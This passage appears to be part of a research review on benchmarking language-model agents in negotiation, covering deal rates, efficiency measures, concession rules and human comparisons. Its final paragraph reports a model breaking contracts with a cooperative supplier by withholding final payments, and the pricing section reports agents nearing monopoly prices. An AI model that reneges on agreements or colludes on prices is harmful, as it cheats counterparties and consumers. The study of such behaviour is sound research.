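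Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. When a beneficial trade was possible, the models reached a deal in 86 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on model and role. The reasoning model o3 asked for about three times its minimum price when selling, then made large concessions. It captured 77 per cent of the gain from trade as a seller and 47 per cent as a buyer, and had the highest deal rate in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it captured only 24 per cent of the gain and closed the fewest deals.

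In a third of the listings no beneficial trade was possible, so the right result was no deal. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 accepted a losing price 11.5 per cent of the time. An evaluator who used only the listings where gains were possible would have missed this weakness, because every model's violation rate there was below 1 per cent.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online business, uses a more one-sided standard. Its ideal buyer closes every deal with an honest supplier at the supplier's minimum price, so a perfect score would leave the supplier with no gain. Every model settled at least 96 per cent of its sessions with honest suppliers, but the agents that captured the most per deal sometimes held out for so long that talks failed. This score measures how well an agent bargains for its owner, but it is a poor measure of Pareto optimality because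 every price both sides could accept is on the Pareto frontier.

### One set of agents, two verdicts

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, chose a game for which they could calculate an equilibrium under private information. A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer resells them for 60. The buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Each has a discount factor, known to both, that reduces the value of a late deal. With a factor of 0.9, a profit agreed in round three counts for 0.9², or 81 per cent, of its full value. With a factor of 0.4, it counts for 16 per cent.

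In equilibrium, the two sides settle in one or two rounds. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts the seller's opening offer, while a low-demand buyer reveals its low demand by refusing and making a counter-offer. Before discounting, the two sides achieve almost all of the first-best gain, which is possible because only one side has private information and some contract always benefits both.

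Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table compares three model tiers with the equilibrium. The gains are shares of the first-best, and the last column is the proportion of negotiations in which one side accepted a contract worse than no deal.

| Agents | Average rounds | Gains, ignoring delay | Gains, counting delay | Loss-making contracts |
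|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

Taken together, the models captured 95.4 per cent of the first-best gain if we ignore delay, but only 66.2 per cent if we count it. Private information explains little of this 33.8-point shortfall, because the equilibrium loses only 3.6 points to it. Most of the rest comes from haggling for about three rounds when one or two would have been enough.

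The ranking also depends on the measure used. The flagship models rank first when delay is not penalised and last, by a very small margin, when it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max both captured 98.7 per cent of the gain before discounting for delay, but after discounting Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 79.3 per cent and Qwen3-Max 50.8 per cent.

Neither column shows whether a deal harmed one side. Suppose a contract produces a joint profit of 100, but the buyer gains 120 and the seller loses 20. The contract counts as fully efficient and is on the Pareto frontier, even though the seller should have walked away. This is how the baseline models could capture 91 per cent of the gain while accepting loss-making contracts in almost a fifth of their negotiations.

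The right verdict depends on how much delay hurts the user. Language models exchange offers within seconds, so a firm may lose nothing if they take three rounds, and Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test. But the agents' instructions included the discount factors, so an assessor judging how well they pursued their assigned goal should count the delay. An assessor judging whether a firm would have made money might ignore it.

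An equilibrium is also an unreliable standard for grading a single agent, because it assumes that the other side follows its equilibrium strategy. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a hand-written bargaining program designed to allow for opponents who don't. It never demands more than 80 per cent of the money at stake, even if the equilibrium demand is higher, because people often reject lopsided offers although they lose money by doing so.

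### A simple rule for making concessions

A negotiator can instead follow a simple rule much like Simon's satisficing, accepting any offer that meets its current target and lowering the target as the deadline approaches. If η₁ is the opening target, η₀ is the utility of no deal, and T is the last turn, the target at turn t is

η(t) = η₀ + (η₁ − η₀) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β)),

where a smaller β means holding out longer. With an opening target of 40, nothing to gain from no deal and ten turns, the target at turn five is 20 if β is 1 and 30 if β is one half.

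*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) compared this rule with Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main setting, a caterer and a customer negotiate a contract for 11 weeks of payments and deliveries. In the harder versions, ingredient prices fluctuate, food spoils and some supplies never arrive. A contract's value to each side is the average utility that side would get if both kept to the contract for as long as the other did. To find the frontier, a program with access to both sides' information searches for the contract that is best for one side while giving the other a fixed utility, then repeats the search with different fixed utilities.

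The models reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations. Without uncertainty, some of their contracts were on the frontier, but in one highly uncertain version, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Across all versions, 15.1 per cent of deals left a party worse off than no deal. The models seldom included terms for deliveries that fell short, although such terms could have made better contracts possible.

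The concession rule did better than the models, and its advantage grew with uncertainty. Each side using the rule knew only its own private information and relied on rough estimates, such as average ingredient prices. Private information alone therefore doesn't explain the models' worse results, since the rule found contracts that benefited both sides without either side revealing what it knew. But the comparison somewhat favours the rule, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many different minimum targets and plotted the frontier of the results, while each model pairing's score was an average of three contracts. Comparing the models with the rule's average result at one setting would be fairer.

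### People and Bayesian traders

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and programs trade coloured chips from the same starting positions. Three players each begin with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, the second can buy it for a green chip, so the seller gains $0.30 and the buyer $0.40. The study compares results with the highest total gain that leaves no player worse off than at the start, which a computer can calculate from everyone's values.

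The 216 human participants played in groups of three, with 72 people each in the two-, three- and four-colour versions. In the three-colour version, people captured 59 per cent of this maximum on average, and language models captured up to 62 per cent. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. A Bayesian program written for the game captured between 74 and 80 per cent, depending on the number of colours. It tracked which values the other players might have, ruled out those that conflicted with each acceptance or refusal, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

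GPT-4o matched people, but this is a modest achievement because both could have gained more. The Bayesian program faced the same private information and did much better. However, it had an advantage because its designer knew the rules and the range of possible values, and Qian and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in real negotiations that depend on trust.

People and GPT-4o also reached their similar totals by trading differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. These generous trades worked well enough within a group of identical models, but Qian and colleagues did not mix the groups. Such a generous player could do badly against the Bayesian program, which asked for more chips than it offered.

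### Newer models and harder tasks

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times since. The leading models in the other studies have successors too, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models that Sajja and colleagues tested. The scores apply to particular versions, so a current model might do better or worse on the same tasks.

Loss-making deals almost disappeared among the stronger models in Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, but newer models in Sajja and colleagues' study still accepted contracts that were bad for one party 15.1 per cent of the time. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A supply-chain agent can check a contract with a short calculation, while a caterer has to estimate how 11 weeks of prices, spoilage and missing deliveries will affect its profit. Newer models may therefore avoid simple mistakes but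 still misjudge complicated contracts.

### Changing the rules or training the agents

The same model can also score better under different rules. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, worked with the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for messages between agents from different developers. The protocol determines how messages travel but does not make the resulting deals efficient. They added fixed rules for making and answering offers, and tested two models in 30 trials per condition. In free-form conversation, one model reached agreement in about 97 per cent of trials and the other in about 93 per cent. With the rules, both reached agreement in every trial. This is weak evidence of perfect reliability, because agents that failed 5 per cent of the time would still complete 30 trials without a failure about one time in five. They also found that their software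 had missed some deals in the free-form conversations, which had made the original difference look larger.

They then ran auctions in which the highest bidder won but the price depended on the competing bid. Under these rules, an agent can never do better than by bidding what the item is worth to it. The item went to the agent that valued it most in every auction, even though only one of the two models always bid its true value. The other did so in only 3.3 per cent of trials, although its bids were usually close. If two agents value an item at 80 and 60, for example, and bid 78 and 61, the agent that values it more still wins. As with the zero-intelligence traders, perfect efficiency came partly from the rules and didn't require perfect bidding. In a third task, three agents had to divide items fairly, and they succeeded in only 4.2 per cent of trials.

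Training can raise one score at the expense of another. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on examples of another model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiating with itself. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gain when they reached a deal but made deals less frequent. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model negotiates repeatedly and receives a reward based on the result. Deals became more frequent again, but the models' share of the gain fell. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

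A developer may not notice the harm to efficiency, because the agent can become more profitable at the same time. Suppose an agent's average share of the gain from a deal rises from 20 to 40 per cent while its deal rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent. If the deals are otherwise similar, the agent now gets 24 per cent of the available gain instead of 18, but the two sides together get only 60 per cent instead of 90. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since o3 had both the largest share and the highest deal rate in the tournament.

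*Learning to Sell* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a seller that negotiates with several buyers over several products and can send only a limited number of messages. The seller must also decide which conversations to continue, so a low deal rate may result from sensible choices.

### What the scores leave out

Most of the scores don't deduct the cost of computation. AgenticPay takes off 1 per cent for each extra round, but an agent loses nothing by thinking for longer within a round. When Liu and colleagues had one model simulate its opponent and compare several possible moves, its score on a sample of 32 tasks rose from 24.5 to 25.9. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on the price of the extra computation and the size of the deal. An agent that used 50,000 tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, at $8 per million would spend $0.40 on the negotiation. AgenticPay's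 items include a monthly rent of $5,000, for which $0.40 hardly matters, and a $2 drink, for which it could be more than the whole gain. The program in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* typically chooses its move in less than a millisecond, so it could be the better choice for small deals even if a language model negotiated slightly better terms.

The scores also count only the parties to the deal. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), agents set prices for competing firms. The table gives two benchmarks from one of the paper's simulated markets. Consumer surplus is what goods are worth to buyers minus what buyers pay for them.

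| Benchmark | Firms' profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| Firms act as one monopoly | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

Moving from competition to monopoly is a Pareto improvement for the firms if they share the extra profit. A benchmark that scored only the firms would therefore score monopoly above competition, even though consumer surplus falls by 38.8 and total surplus by 15.9. The language models came close to monopoly under one set-up, where consumer surplus was 33.7. Under another, which included changes to the information the agents received, consumer surplus rose to 66.1.

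Finally, benchmark scores assume that the values in the prompt are correct. Real users rarely know what each day of faster delivery is worth to them in dollars, and may answer inconsistently if asked, as people and models do in tests of revealed preference. These values can affect the ranking. In AgenticPay, each extra unit of a favourable contract term is worth the same amount. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts assuming that each extra unit is worth less than the last, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the product of the two sides' gains.

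The prompt may also omit things that the user cares about, such as keeping promises. Sajja and colleagues gave their models contracts to carry out and told them only to maximise utility. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing a customer, broke its contract with a cooperative supplier in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. It averaged a utility of 366, compared with 344 for a program that kept its contracts. When Sajja and colleagues forbade such breaches or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches became much rarer, and the models usually earned less utility as the original prompt defined it. A restaurant that needs its supplier next month would probably still prefer these more honest agents.
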